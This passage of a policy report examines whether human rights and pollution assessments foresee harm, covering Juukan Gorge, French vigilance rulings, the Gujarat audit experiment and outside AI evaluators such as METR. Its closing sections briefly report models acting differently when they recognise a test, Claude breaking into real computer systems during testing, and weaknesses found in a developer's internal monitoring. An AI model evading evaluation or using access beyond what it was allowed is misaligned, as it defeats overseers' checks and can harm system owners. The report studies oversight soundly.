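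In July 2020 Rio Tinto was still the benchmark's highest-ranked extractive company, with a score in the second-highest band. Thirty-five Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander and human rights organisations called on the benchmark to suspend the company. ALHR's *Rio Tinto must be stripped of prestigious human rights ranking* (2020), a statement from one of them, cites the precedent of Vale, a Brazilian mining company that the benchmark suspended in 2019 after one of its dams collapsed. Keren Adams of the Human Rights Law Centre, which helped coordinate the appeal, argued that an unreliable ranking can make things worse by creating the illusion that all is well inside a company.

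The benchmark's managers did not go that far. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *CHRB response to the destruction of a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site*, they attached a statement about the blast to Rio Tinto's latest results. They accepted that it would be misleading to keep ranking the company top in mining without mentioning the destruction.

Rio Tinto responded a week later with its *Comment on Corporate Human Rights Benchmark and World Benchmarking Alliance Statement* (2020). The company apologised for the distress it had caused and promised to keep supporting the benchmark. It pointed out that the benchmark covers how companies respond to harm as well as how they prevent it, and said it expected the assessors to examine its board review and its talks with the PKKP. The company described the method fairly, since remedy is part of the Guiding Principles. Including remedy also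 means that a company can earn credit for dealing well with a disaster it caused.

The score may have accurately measured Rio Tinto's policies. The board's review described the company's internal standards on heritage as appropriately high, and Harvey, a critic, thought the shelters would have survived if the company had followed those standards at Brockman 4. But researchers could not have learned from published documents that a planning system no longer listed the two rock shelters.

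### Testing whether high scores go with fewer abuses

One disaster at a high-scoring company cannot show that the scores are useless. Rio Tinto reviewed more than 1,000 heritage sites in the months after the blast, and a company with that many sites may cause serious harm at one of them even if it is more careful than its rivals. A proper test would compare companies' scores in one year with the number of serious abuses over the next several years, adjusting for each company's size, industry and countries of operation.

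The alliance has some of the material for such a test. Since 2018 its researchers have assessed how companies responded to 870 allegations of severe harm, 57 per cent of them in supply chains. The 2024 report breaks these down by industry and type of abuse but does not compare them with the scores. It also finds that companies that made human rights part of everyday management tended to improve in other areas, and that doing so accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in that improvement. Different parts of the score are therefore correlated, but they all rest largely on company disclosures, so the correlation does not show that any of them tracks what happens to workers or communities.

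Counting allegations would also give a biased measure of harm. Suppose two mining companies each commit ten serious abuses. The first runs complaint lines in local languages and publishes where it works, so eight of its abuses become public. The second does neither, so only two become public. A researcher counting allegations would conclude that the more open company, which probably has the higher score, is four times as harmful. The alliance warns that a lack of recorded allegations may reflect poor recording. The French study that used news controversies to measure harm has the same problem.

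An investigator could avoid some of these problems by using the same checklist to inspect a random sample of sites at companies with high and low scores. The study would be expensive and the companies would have to let the inspectors in, but it would give a better idea of how reliable the scores are than another round of disclosures could.

### The 2026 results

The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that 80 per cent of the roughly 100 companies in its latest results improved on their previous assessment. The rest, including several former top performers, stagnated or regressed. The alliance had planned to focus this round on companies that already did better than others in their industry, so the share that improved is probably lower among large companies in general.

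Rio Tinto ranks third, with 90 out of 100. It has the full 100 points for remedy and complaints procedures, 90 for due diligence and 66.7 for board accountability. The alliance simplified its scoring in 2024, so the new total is not directly comparable with the old ones. The results page now lists five scored areas instead of seven, with no separate columns for industry-specific practices or responses to serious allegations. The totals of the top ten companies match a weighted average of the five listed areas.

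The high score may reflect real reform. By the end of 2020 Rio Tinto had made the manager of each mine responsible for relations with traditional owners, moved doubtful sites from "cleared for mining" back to "protected", and drawn 350-metre buffer zones around the most important sites in the Pilbara. It had also promised not to enforce the gag clauses. These changes address what went wrong at Juukan Gorge more directly than a new policy statement would. But Rio Tinto also led its industry in the ranking before the blast, so its current position is weak evidence that the changes are working.

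Only 10 per cent of the companies assess whether risks to human rights stem from their business model or strategy. This was the central issue at Juukan Gorge, where the shelters stood in the way of valuable ore. The same problem is common in supply chains. 87 per cent of companies write human rights into their contracts with suppliers, but only 39 per cent commit to responsible purchasing, which includes paying on time. A supplier that is pressed to lower its prices and paid late will find it harder to meet the standards in the contract.

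The World Benchmarking Alliance also assesses technology companies, about which outsiders have even less information. Its *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but none discloses the results of its human rights impact assessments. The companies may have carried out assessments, even good ones, and kept them private. The Australian parliament could trace the warnings about Juukan Gorge because it could ask for surveys, a consent application and four pit designs. When an AI product harms someone and the assessment is secret, an outsider can't tell whether the company failed to foresee the harm or foresaw it and went ahead.

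## Court rulings under the French duty of vigilance law

Companies can keep their impact assessments private, but lawsuits make some of them public. Since 2017, people have been able to sue large French companies over the quality of their due diligence. In these cases, judges must establish what the company should have examined and what it already knew. If the claimants seek damages, the judges must also decide whether better due diligence would have prevented the harm, which neither the environmental audits nor the benchmark could settle.

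### What the law requires

France passed the law in 2017 in response to the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building of garment workshops in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people. It covers French companies that, with their subsidiaries, employ at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide for two years running. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. The plan must cover the company, the companies it controls, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship.

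Every plan starts with a risk map, in which the company identifies, analyses and ranks its risks. The company must then explain how it regularly checks its subsidiaries and suppliers against the map, and what it does to prevent serious harm. It also needs a warning channel, developed with its trade unions, and a way to monitor whether its measures work.

If a company does not comply within three months of a formal notice, anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court in Paris to order it to do so, even if nobody has been harmed. The court can add a daily fine. Victims can also claim damages under a separate article, which requires a company in breach to compensate for harm that compliance would have prevented. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, stressed in 2017 that liability requires a direct causal link between the breach and the harm. A parent company is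 not liable merely because its subsidiary did wrong.

The law imposes a duty of effort rather than result, so a company must take proper care to prevent harm but does not have to guarantee that none occurs. A company with a poor plan breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. If a disaster does happen, failing to predict it is not a fault in itself, and a company with a sound plan may escape liability. In a damages case, judges decide what a reasonable company would have looked for when they already know what happened.

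The first ruling on the substance of a vigilance plan concerned La Poste, the French postal group. A trade union accused it of ignoring subcontractors' use of undocumented workers. A Paris court ordered La Poste to improve its plan in December 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *French Judges Rule on Corporate Duty of Vigilance Obligations* (2025), the appeal judges found that the company had described its risks too generally. A risk map has to rank risks, partly by severity, and the company has to base its supplier checks on that map. An inspector could work out whose records to check from an entry such as "undocumented workers at parcel subcontractors", but not from "labour conditions in the supply chain". The judges also faulted the warning channel, because La Poste had little more than slides from a meeting as evidence that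 it had developed the channel with the unions.

### The dismissals at Gebze

In 2012 the French cosmetics company Yves Rocher bought 51 per cent of two Turkish companies that made and sold the Flormar brand. The founder's two sons kept the other 49 per cent and continued to run the business, including a factory at Gebze, near Istanbul. In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began recruiting there. By early April, 157 of the 379 workers had joined and the union had won official recognition. The factory's managers challenged the recognition in court and began dismissing union members, more than 130 of them by September.

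According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), Turkish labour inspectors reported in June 2018 that the employer had oppressed the union's members. The parent company sent auditors in July, brought the Turkish companies under its direct supervision and changed the local management. In March 2019 the factory settled with 126 of the people it had dismissed, but dismissed more union members that year.

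The union sued the parent company, along with 81 former workers and the campaign groups Sherpa and ActionAid France. They sought damages and an order to improve the vigilance plan, but dropped their request for the order after Yves Rocher sold the Turkish companies in 2024. On 12 March 2026 the court found the parent liable and awarded damages, the first time a court had done so under the law.

The court awarded compensation to only six of the 81 workers. They received €8,000 each, though women had asked for €70,000 and men for €45,000. The court barred the claims of the 72 workers who had signed the settlement, because it considered that they had already been compensated for the same harm. It also awarded nothing to one worker who had already won compensation in Turkey, or to two who had sent copies of their identity cards but no statement about how they lost their jobs. The union received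 €40,000, and the two campaign groups each received the symbolic euro they had requested. The court rejected claims about health and safety and about discrimination against women, because it found no objective evidence to support the workers' statements.

Völkerrechtsblog's *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (2026) criticises the exclusion of the 72 workers. The parent had its own legal duty and had not signed the settlement, so its breach arguably gave the workers a separate claim, especially for the violation of their right to join a union. Workers who need money quickly will now tend to settle with the local employer and lose any claim in France. The court found that the 72 had not shown any separate harm. Its decision also limits what anyone can learn from the case, because the judges did not rule on the 72 dismissals individually.

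### A risk map without subsidiaries

The parent's vigilance plans for 2017 and 2018 mapped risks among its suppliers but not its subsidiaries. The company said it had started with suppliers because it had the least oversight there and judged the risks to be highest, and that it began to include its own operations in 2019. It also pointed to a code of conduct it had sent to staff in Turkey.

The judges agreed that a company cannot deal with every risk at once, and cited the UN Guiding Principles on starting with the most severe. But a company cannot know how its subsidiaries' risks compare with its suppliers' until it has examined the subsidiaries. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, take the ruling to mean that a company may rank risks but may not exclude a whole category of activity that the law covers. The prioritisation defence was particularly weak for the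 2018 plan, which the company annexed to a report dated May 2019. The wave of dismissals had begun a year earlier, and the plan still omitted the subsidiaries. Auditors the company hired in 2020 also noticed the omission, and mentioned a problem with water permits in Morocco as well as the conflict in Turkey.

The assessment failed the first of the four questions because the plan did not cover the place where the harm occurred. Yet the company had been warned six years earlier, when the consultancy Mercer carried out a social audit for it before it bought the Turkish businesses. Mercer said it was not an expert on the subject, but reported that Turkish companies tended to avoid unions so that they would not have to sign collective agreements. It said some companies gathered information from their workers to learn of union recruitment drives in time to take "precautions". It also named Petrol-İş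 as the union most likely to negotiate an agreement at the factory.

Few predictions in the environmental audits were as specific as this one. But Mercer described a risk to the buyer's wage bill, so readers in 2012 may not have seen it as a warning about people's rights. The company argued in court that the audit had revealed no risk, and that outside sources described general trends in Turkey that did not apply to its factory. The judges disagreed, citing publications from 2010, 2015 and 2019 by the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, which gave concrete accounts of violations in Turkish workplaces. Only the 2019 publications came too late to inform the first plan.

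The company also claimed that local managers had hidden the dismissals until late May 2018. The judges did not believe this, because the company's own evidence included emails showing that the parent knew in early April about the union and the subsidiary's campaign against it. The emails included concerns that labour costs could rise by 40 per cent within one to three years.

Foreseeability in this sense is less demanding than the forecasting that environmental auditors check. The judges required only that the company had the information to identify the risk and judge how serious it was. They did not ask how likely the dismissals were, or how high a competent assessor would have ranked them. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict harm. The court examined one warning that came true, and a company of this size probably has similar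 warnings on file about many things that never happened.

### Would a better plan have prevented the dismissals?

To award damages, the judges had to find that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. They reasoned that the parent company had enough information to recognise the risk. The parent also claimed to have reacted at once, with an action plan in June 2018 and a change of management, and the judges treated this as an admission that it had the power and means to intervene. They concluded that the workers dismissed up to 2019 would have kept their jobs if the parent had taken the risk seriously from the start.

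The company argued that the workers had at most lost a chance of avoiding dismissal. French courts can scale damages to the size of a lost chance, so someone who lost a 40 per cent chance of avoiding an €8,000 loss would receive €3,200. The judges awarded full compensation instead.

Bright and colleagues report that other legal scholars have criticised this reasoning. The critics argue that if overlooking a serious risk is enough to show that the harm was avoidable, a poor plan comes close to creating a presumption of causation. They also object to using what the parent company did after the harm as evidence of what it could have achieved before. This objection can be tested against the dates in the judgment.

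| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2018 | The factory dismisses its first 12 union members, including one of the six who later won damages |
| Early April 2018 | The parent learns of the union and of the subsidiary's action against it |
| 7 May 2018 | Date of the report containing the parent's 2017 plan |
| June and July 2018 | The parent adopts an action plan and sends auditors |
| January to April 2019 | The factory dismisses four more of the six |
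| 9 May 2019 | Date of the report containing the parent's 2018 plan |
| 9 July 2019 | The factory dismisses the last of the six |

One of the six workers lost his job more than six weeks before the date of the report containing the first plan. The law was already a year old, and the parent company had the 2012 audit, so it could have started mapping risks earlier and told the factory's managers to leave union members alone. But the judges do not explain how this would have happened in time.

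The other five lost their jobs after the parent company intervened. The last of them said that he handed out union leaflets during breaks and that the managers dismissed him a week later, four months after the settlement. If auditors, new managers and direct supervision did not protect these people, an entry in a risk map probably would not have either.

This doesn't clear the company, which certainly knew about the risk by 2019 and, as majority owner, could presumably have required its own approval for every dismissal. Its intervention may have been too weak. But the repairs show only that the parent had some power over the factory, not that a better risk map would have led it to use that power in time. The emails suggest a reason to doubt that it would have, because the parent did not want to agree to the pay rise the union might win. At Juukan Gorge in 2013, Rio Tinto also had the necessary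 information and a commercial reason not to act on it.

In American federal courts, under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use later repairs to prove negligence, partly because owners might otherwise hesitate to make them. The claimant can use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes it. The French judges reasonably used the repairs to show feasibility, but they had little other evidence that the precaution would have worked.

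Their conclusion is more convincing for the workers the factory dismissed between May and September 2018, when the parent company knew about the conflict but had not yet brought it under control. Most of them had signed the settlement and so received nothing from the court. For the six who did receive damages, an award for a lost chance would have fitted the evidence better.

### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

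Yves Rocher had left out companies that it owned, whereas the case against TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas group, was about harm from customers' use of its products. Companies usually divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its refineries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions that result from its activities, including those from the fuel its customers burn. In 2024, the group's Scope 1 and 2 emissions were 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its Scope 3 emissions were an estimated 342 million tonnes.

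The vigilance plan's risk map included the 34 million tonnes but not the 342 million. Four environmental organisations and the City of Paris argued that this made the plan incomplete. TotalEnergies replied that the law does not cover climate change, because it is a global problem with many causes. It also argued that it could not control its customers' emissions, and that the law refers to subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers but not to customers. According to *Victory*, a statement by Notre Affaire à Tous, one of the claimants, the public prosecutor agreed with the company that the law does not cover climate risks.

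The Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), which the claimants published in English translation, went against the company on both points. The judges held that the law covers climate change, because Parliament had meant the word "environment" in its broadest sense. They did not add customers to the list of businesses that a company must supervise, but they gave two reasons for finding that customers' emissions "result" from the group's own activities, as the law requires.

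The first was causal. Once a company has extracted, refined and sold a barrel of oil, someone will burn it, and the company can calculate how much carbon dioxide that releases. When and where it is burned makes no difference to the climate. The judges quoted the UK Supreme Court, which reasoned the same way in 2024 about a planned oil site in Surrey.

The second reason was that TotalEnergies could influence its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells, as the company acknowledged. *TotalEnergies* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the strength of the causal link and this influence as a two-part test, which courts could also apply to other companies whose products generate significant emissions.

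The court gave TotalEnergies six months to add the Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to deal with them. It set no daily fine. The claimants had also asked the court to order cuts in oil and gas production and an end to new fields, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The judges refused because the law leaves the choice of measures to the company, though courts can check whether those measures are reasonable, concrete and consistent with the risk map. They postponed that check until the company had completed its plan, and also postponed a separate claim about ecological damage. The next hearing is on 21 January 2027.

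TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the refusal on the day of the ruling. It said it would supplement its plan with material from its sustainability report, which already described how it was helping customers reduce their emissions. A month later it appealed. According to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026), the company argues that the law does not apply to consumers' use of its products. The appeal does not suspend the order, as Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) explains. The six months run from formal service of the judgment, so the deadline cannot fall before 25 December 2026.

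TotalEnergies had already foreseen the harm in this case. It had reported its Scope 3 emissions since 2016, and the 2024 figure appears elsewhere in the same annual document as the vigilance plan. Once a harm is in the risk map, however, the company has to plan measures against it, and a court can review them. The company could change its investments as a result, or it could only copy text from one chapter to another. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) describes the judgment as combining wider duties with judicial restraint. The value of the wider duties will depend on how strictly the judges examine the new plan.

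Australia's High Court reached a similar conclusion under planning law in October 2026. Verfassungsblog reports that the court held, by three judges to two, that a planning authority could not simply say it had considered a coal mine's Scope 3 emissions, which made up 98 per cent of the total. The authority had to show that it had considered planning conditions to limit them.

### Harm that arises when others use a product

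The TotalEnergies ruling does not bind AI developers. It is a first-instance decision under appeal, it concerns fossil fuels, and the French law covers only large companies based in France. But the developer of a general-purpose model could argue, as TotalEnergies did, that the harm comes from what customers do with the product. The court's two reasons help show the strengths and weaknesses of that argument.

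The developer of a language model has a stronger argument on causation than an oil company does. Almost all the oil that a company sells ends up as carbon dioxide, and each tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. A user of a language model may write a wedding speech or a fraudulent email, and the fraud also depends on the user's own decision to commit it. A developer with many millions of users can be almost certain that some will commit fraud, but it cannot say the same of any particular user, and judges cannot calculate the quantity of harm from this near-certainty as they could from oil sales.

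The developer's argument is weaker on influence. An oil company cannot control how far a motorist drives after filling the tank. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change how the model responds, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It loses most of this influence if it releases the model for others to download and run. The judges found both a sufficient causal link and sufficient influence for oil, so they did not say how to weigh a weak causal link against strong influence.

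The judges' reasoning supports the conclusion that a company should not leave a harm out of an assessment just because its customers cause it, if the harm is foreseeable and the company can do something about it. But applying this to a general-purpose model requires deciding which harms are foreseeable, a difficulty the French judges did not face.

### What a lawsuit can reveal

The greatest advantage of a lawsuit as evidence is access to documents. A researcher who scored Yves Rocher from its publications would have found a vigilance plan with all five parts, but not the Mercer audit, the emails about labour costs or the 2020 criticism by the company's own auditors. The judges also compared the company's account with its documents and rejected its claim of concealment as a result.

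The cases are a poor sample of vigilance plans, however. Unions and campaigners choose which companies to sue, and they have little reason to choose one whose plan worked. Some claims also fail for reasons unrelated to the facts, such as a missing statement or a limitation period. Yves Rocher argued for applying Turkish law, whose two-year limit would have ended the case without a finding about the vigilance plans. The judges applied French law because they considered the statute important enough to override the usual rule that the law of the place where the harm occurred applies.

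Judges also look for legal responsibility, which is narrower than a full explanation of why a harm occurred. They did not need to determine whether companies with better risk maps dismiss fewer union members, and they had no similar factories to compare. Their finding that the harm was avoidable concerns one company, and the dates above leave it open to doubt.

Cases under the law have taken years. Workers at Yves Rocher's factory in Gebze lost their jobs in 2018 and 2019 and won damages in 2026. By then the company had sold the factory, so an order to improve its plan would have protected nobody there. The organisations that sued TotalEnergies first wrote to it in October 2018, and the parties spent years disputing which court had jurisdiction and who could sue. An AI developer may replace a model several times in such a period, so a ruling on the original model's assessment would come too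 late for the people who used that model.

### The German law and the EU directive

Future evidence of this kind will depend on laws that governments are now relaxing. The European Union adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, partly on the French model, and narrowed it in early 2026. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, which have until July 2029 to comply. The amendment removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. It also removed the common European rules on civil liability, so victims' right to damages depends on national law. Debevoise notes that member states may keep or introduce stricter rules within limits set by the directive, so France has room to retain its own law.

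Germany passed its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in 2021, after the survey that found fewer than one in five large companies carried out adequate due diligence. Since 2024 the act has applied to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A federal agency enforces it, and a breach does not in itself entitle victims to damages. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual reports companies must publish and to limit fines to serious breaches. The governing parties had already agreed to replace the act when they bring the EU directive into German law. Outsiders will find it harder to learn what a German company knew before something went wrong without these reports or lawsuits like the one against Yves Rocher.

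## Who pays the assessor: the Gujarat pollution audit experiment

Outsiders who cannot see a company's files often rely on an assessor who can, and the company usually chooses and pays that assessor. American mining consultants reportedly lose clients when they forecast polluted water, but nobody has measured how much this distorts their forecasts. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured a similar distortion among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed how a randomly chosen half of the plants got their auditors, and tracked the effect on pollution.

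### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired a private audit firm and negotiated a price. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a standard report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

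The court added safeguards against conflicts of interest. The regulator recertified each team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors can't have done all the tests, so they must have reported some numbers without testing.

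### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of the plants under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in the same places, arriving unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500,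 which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors did not know anyone would check their work, so the researchers could compare ordinary audit reports with the actual pollution.

### False passes and real emissions

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, and put 73 per cent of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. A reading just under the limit probably suited everyone, because it passed the plant without looking suspiciously low.

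Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was 56 per cent, so 29 per cent of readings were false passes. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some misreporting continued. Auditors placed 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

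In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems still showed more pollution reported when the plant was not the firm's client, which suggests that the difference did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest firms. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

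About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (about a fifth of the typical spread of readings). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Neither the environmental audits nor the French studies could use a randomly chosen comparison group to show that a change in assessment reduced harm.

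The fall in pollution probably depended on the regulator as much as on the auditors. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment about one in ten of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. More truthful reports exposed plants to that risk, but would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

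The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat measurements as one package, and added the bonus for accuracy a year later. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of pay alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a generous fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor the next year. Some of the improvement may also have come from paying auditors enough to do the tests. The researchers have evidence that the bonus helped, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

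### Factory audits and the Karachi fire

Clothing brands use a similar arrangement to check working conditions at their suppliers, and in many cases the supplier pays for the audit. A social auditor inspects the factory, often for a day or two, and compares wages, hours and safety with a code of conduct.

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and blocked exits. Weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local firm had carried out the inspection for RINA. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could reasonably have foreseen the arson, but inspectors should check whether workers can get out of a building, whatever might start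 a fire. The case cannot show that payment caused the failure, since a hurried or poorly trained inspector could make the same mistake whoever paid them.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. This was an observational study without repeat inspections, so its results are harder to interpret than the experiment's. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory fixed some after the last visit. Still, the payment result is consistent with the Gujarat findings, and the result for returning auditors suggests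 that familiarity with a factory can also compromise an audit, even when payment does not.

### Four parts of independence

An assessor can be free of a company in some respects and dependent on it in others, so it helps to divide independence into selection, pay, access and control of publication. Selection covers who chooses the assessor and who can end the work. Pay covers the fee and anything else of value the assessor receives. It can be a problem even when the company publishes the result, as when Facebook funded the assessment of its effects in Myanmar. Access is what the assessor can see without relying on the company's goodwill. Control of publication determines whether readers learn what the assessor found.

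These distinctions are useful for AI, where developers have recently begun to let outside assessors into their offices. The best documented arrangements involve METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI systems and reviews what developers say about the systems' risks. The table compares METR's current arrangement at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with the two audit systems in Gujarat.

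| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Plant chooses | Random assignment | Anthropic chooses |
| Pay | Plant pays a negotiated price | Central fund pays a fixed fee | Donors pay; developers give free use of models |
| Access | Three scheduled visits a year | The same | Similar to that of the company's own risk staff |
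| Publication | Full report to the regulator | The same | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |

The experiment changed how auditors were selected and paid but left access and publication much as they were. It therefore provides no direct evidence on whether better access or a right to publish helps, and those are the main changes at Anthropic. The new system in Gujarat also included repeat measurements, and the AI arrangement has no routine equivalent.

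### From reading a report to working inside the company

Anthropic had much more control over METR's earlier work for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report on the danger of its models acting against human intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

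The company deserves credit for allowing that criticism to be published. But even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows, and a reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid a dispute.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms five days before that review appeared. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

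METR's position on pay is relatively strong. By its own account, it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it does not share the problem of the Gujarat auditors whose fees did not cover the tests. However, METR discloses that developers give it significant free use of their models, which matters because an organisation that studies frontier AI would struggle to replace it.

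Anthropic itself chose to invite METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the company can take away whatever authority it has given METR, and that METR is too small for the task and too close socially to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Working in the same office could strengthen such ties, and the study of factory audits gives some reason to worry about familiarity between auditors and the companies they audit. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but these normally work for a public authority that the bank can't dismiss.

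Redaction has already limited what readers can learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe the kinds of evidence involved. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

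In Gujarat, the regulator received the whole report and could act on it, so the public did not need to see every reading. AI assessors could likewise send an unredacted report to a public authority. This would protect commercial secrets while giving the full evidence to someone other than the assessor and the company. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

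Since GPT-4, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. OpenAI says each outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, it coordinated assessments of areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive cybersecurity. Scope matters as much as candour, because an assessor hired to look for one danger may never examine another. METR's reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophic risks, so they would probably not reveal that a tutoring service gives pupils bad advice.

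Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it expertise that a small non-profit may lack, but also a commercial interest in continued AI adoption. If some of Anthropic's investment pays for evaluations of its own models, Accenture will be closer to an auditor under Gujarat's old system than METR is. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, so whether an audit happens at all would depend less on a company's goodwill.

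### The case for insiders

Assessors who are close to a company often know more about it. An engineer who helped to train a model may know which tests gave odd results, which safeguards staff can bypass and which questions an outsider has failed to ask. An honest but completely separate assessor could miss all of this. For its review of an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR relied partly on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which required the company's cooperation.

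Assessors paid by the company can also be candid. Rio Tinto had paid for archaeological work that recognised the importance of Juukan Gorge, and Yves Rocher had paid for the audit that warned of action against unions in Turkey. The archaeologists were recording what was there, and the consultants were advising a buyer on what it was about to acquire. Neither client was paying mainly to satisfy a regulator. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, already knew how they operated and needed a report to satisfy the authorities. Payment by the company is probably most dangerous when it needs the report to win approval, and less so when managers want the information for a decision. AI developers may want one assessment to serve both purposes, since they use it to decide whether to release a model and to reassure the public that the release is safe.

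Embedding evaluators in an AI company is meant to give outsiders some of an insider's knowledge. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. Some dangers appear while staff are using a model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, much as a plant in Gujarat could turn on its pollution controls for a scheduled audit. The reasoning is sound, although Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator.

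Outsiders have also helped to uncover problems that insiders had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Preparing material for METR led staff to transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts but found nothing else as serious. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring within three weeks.

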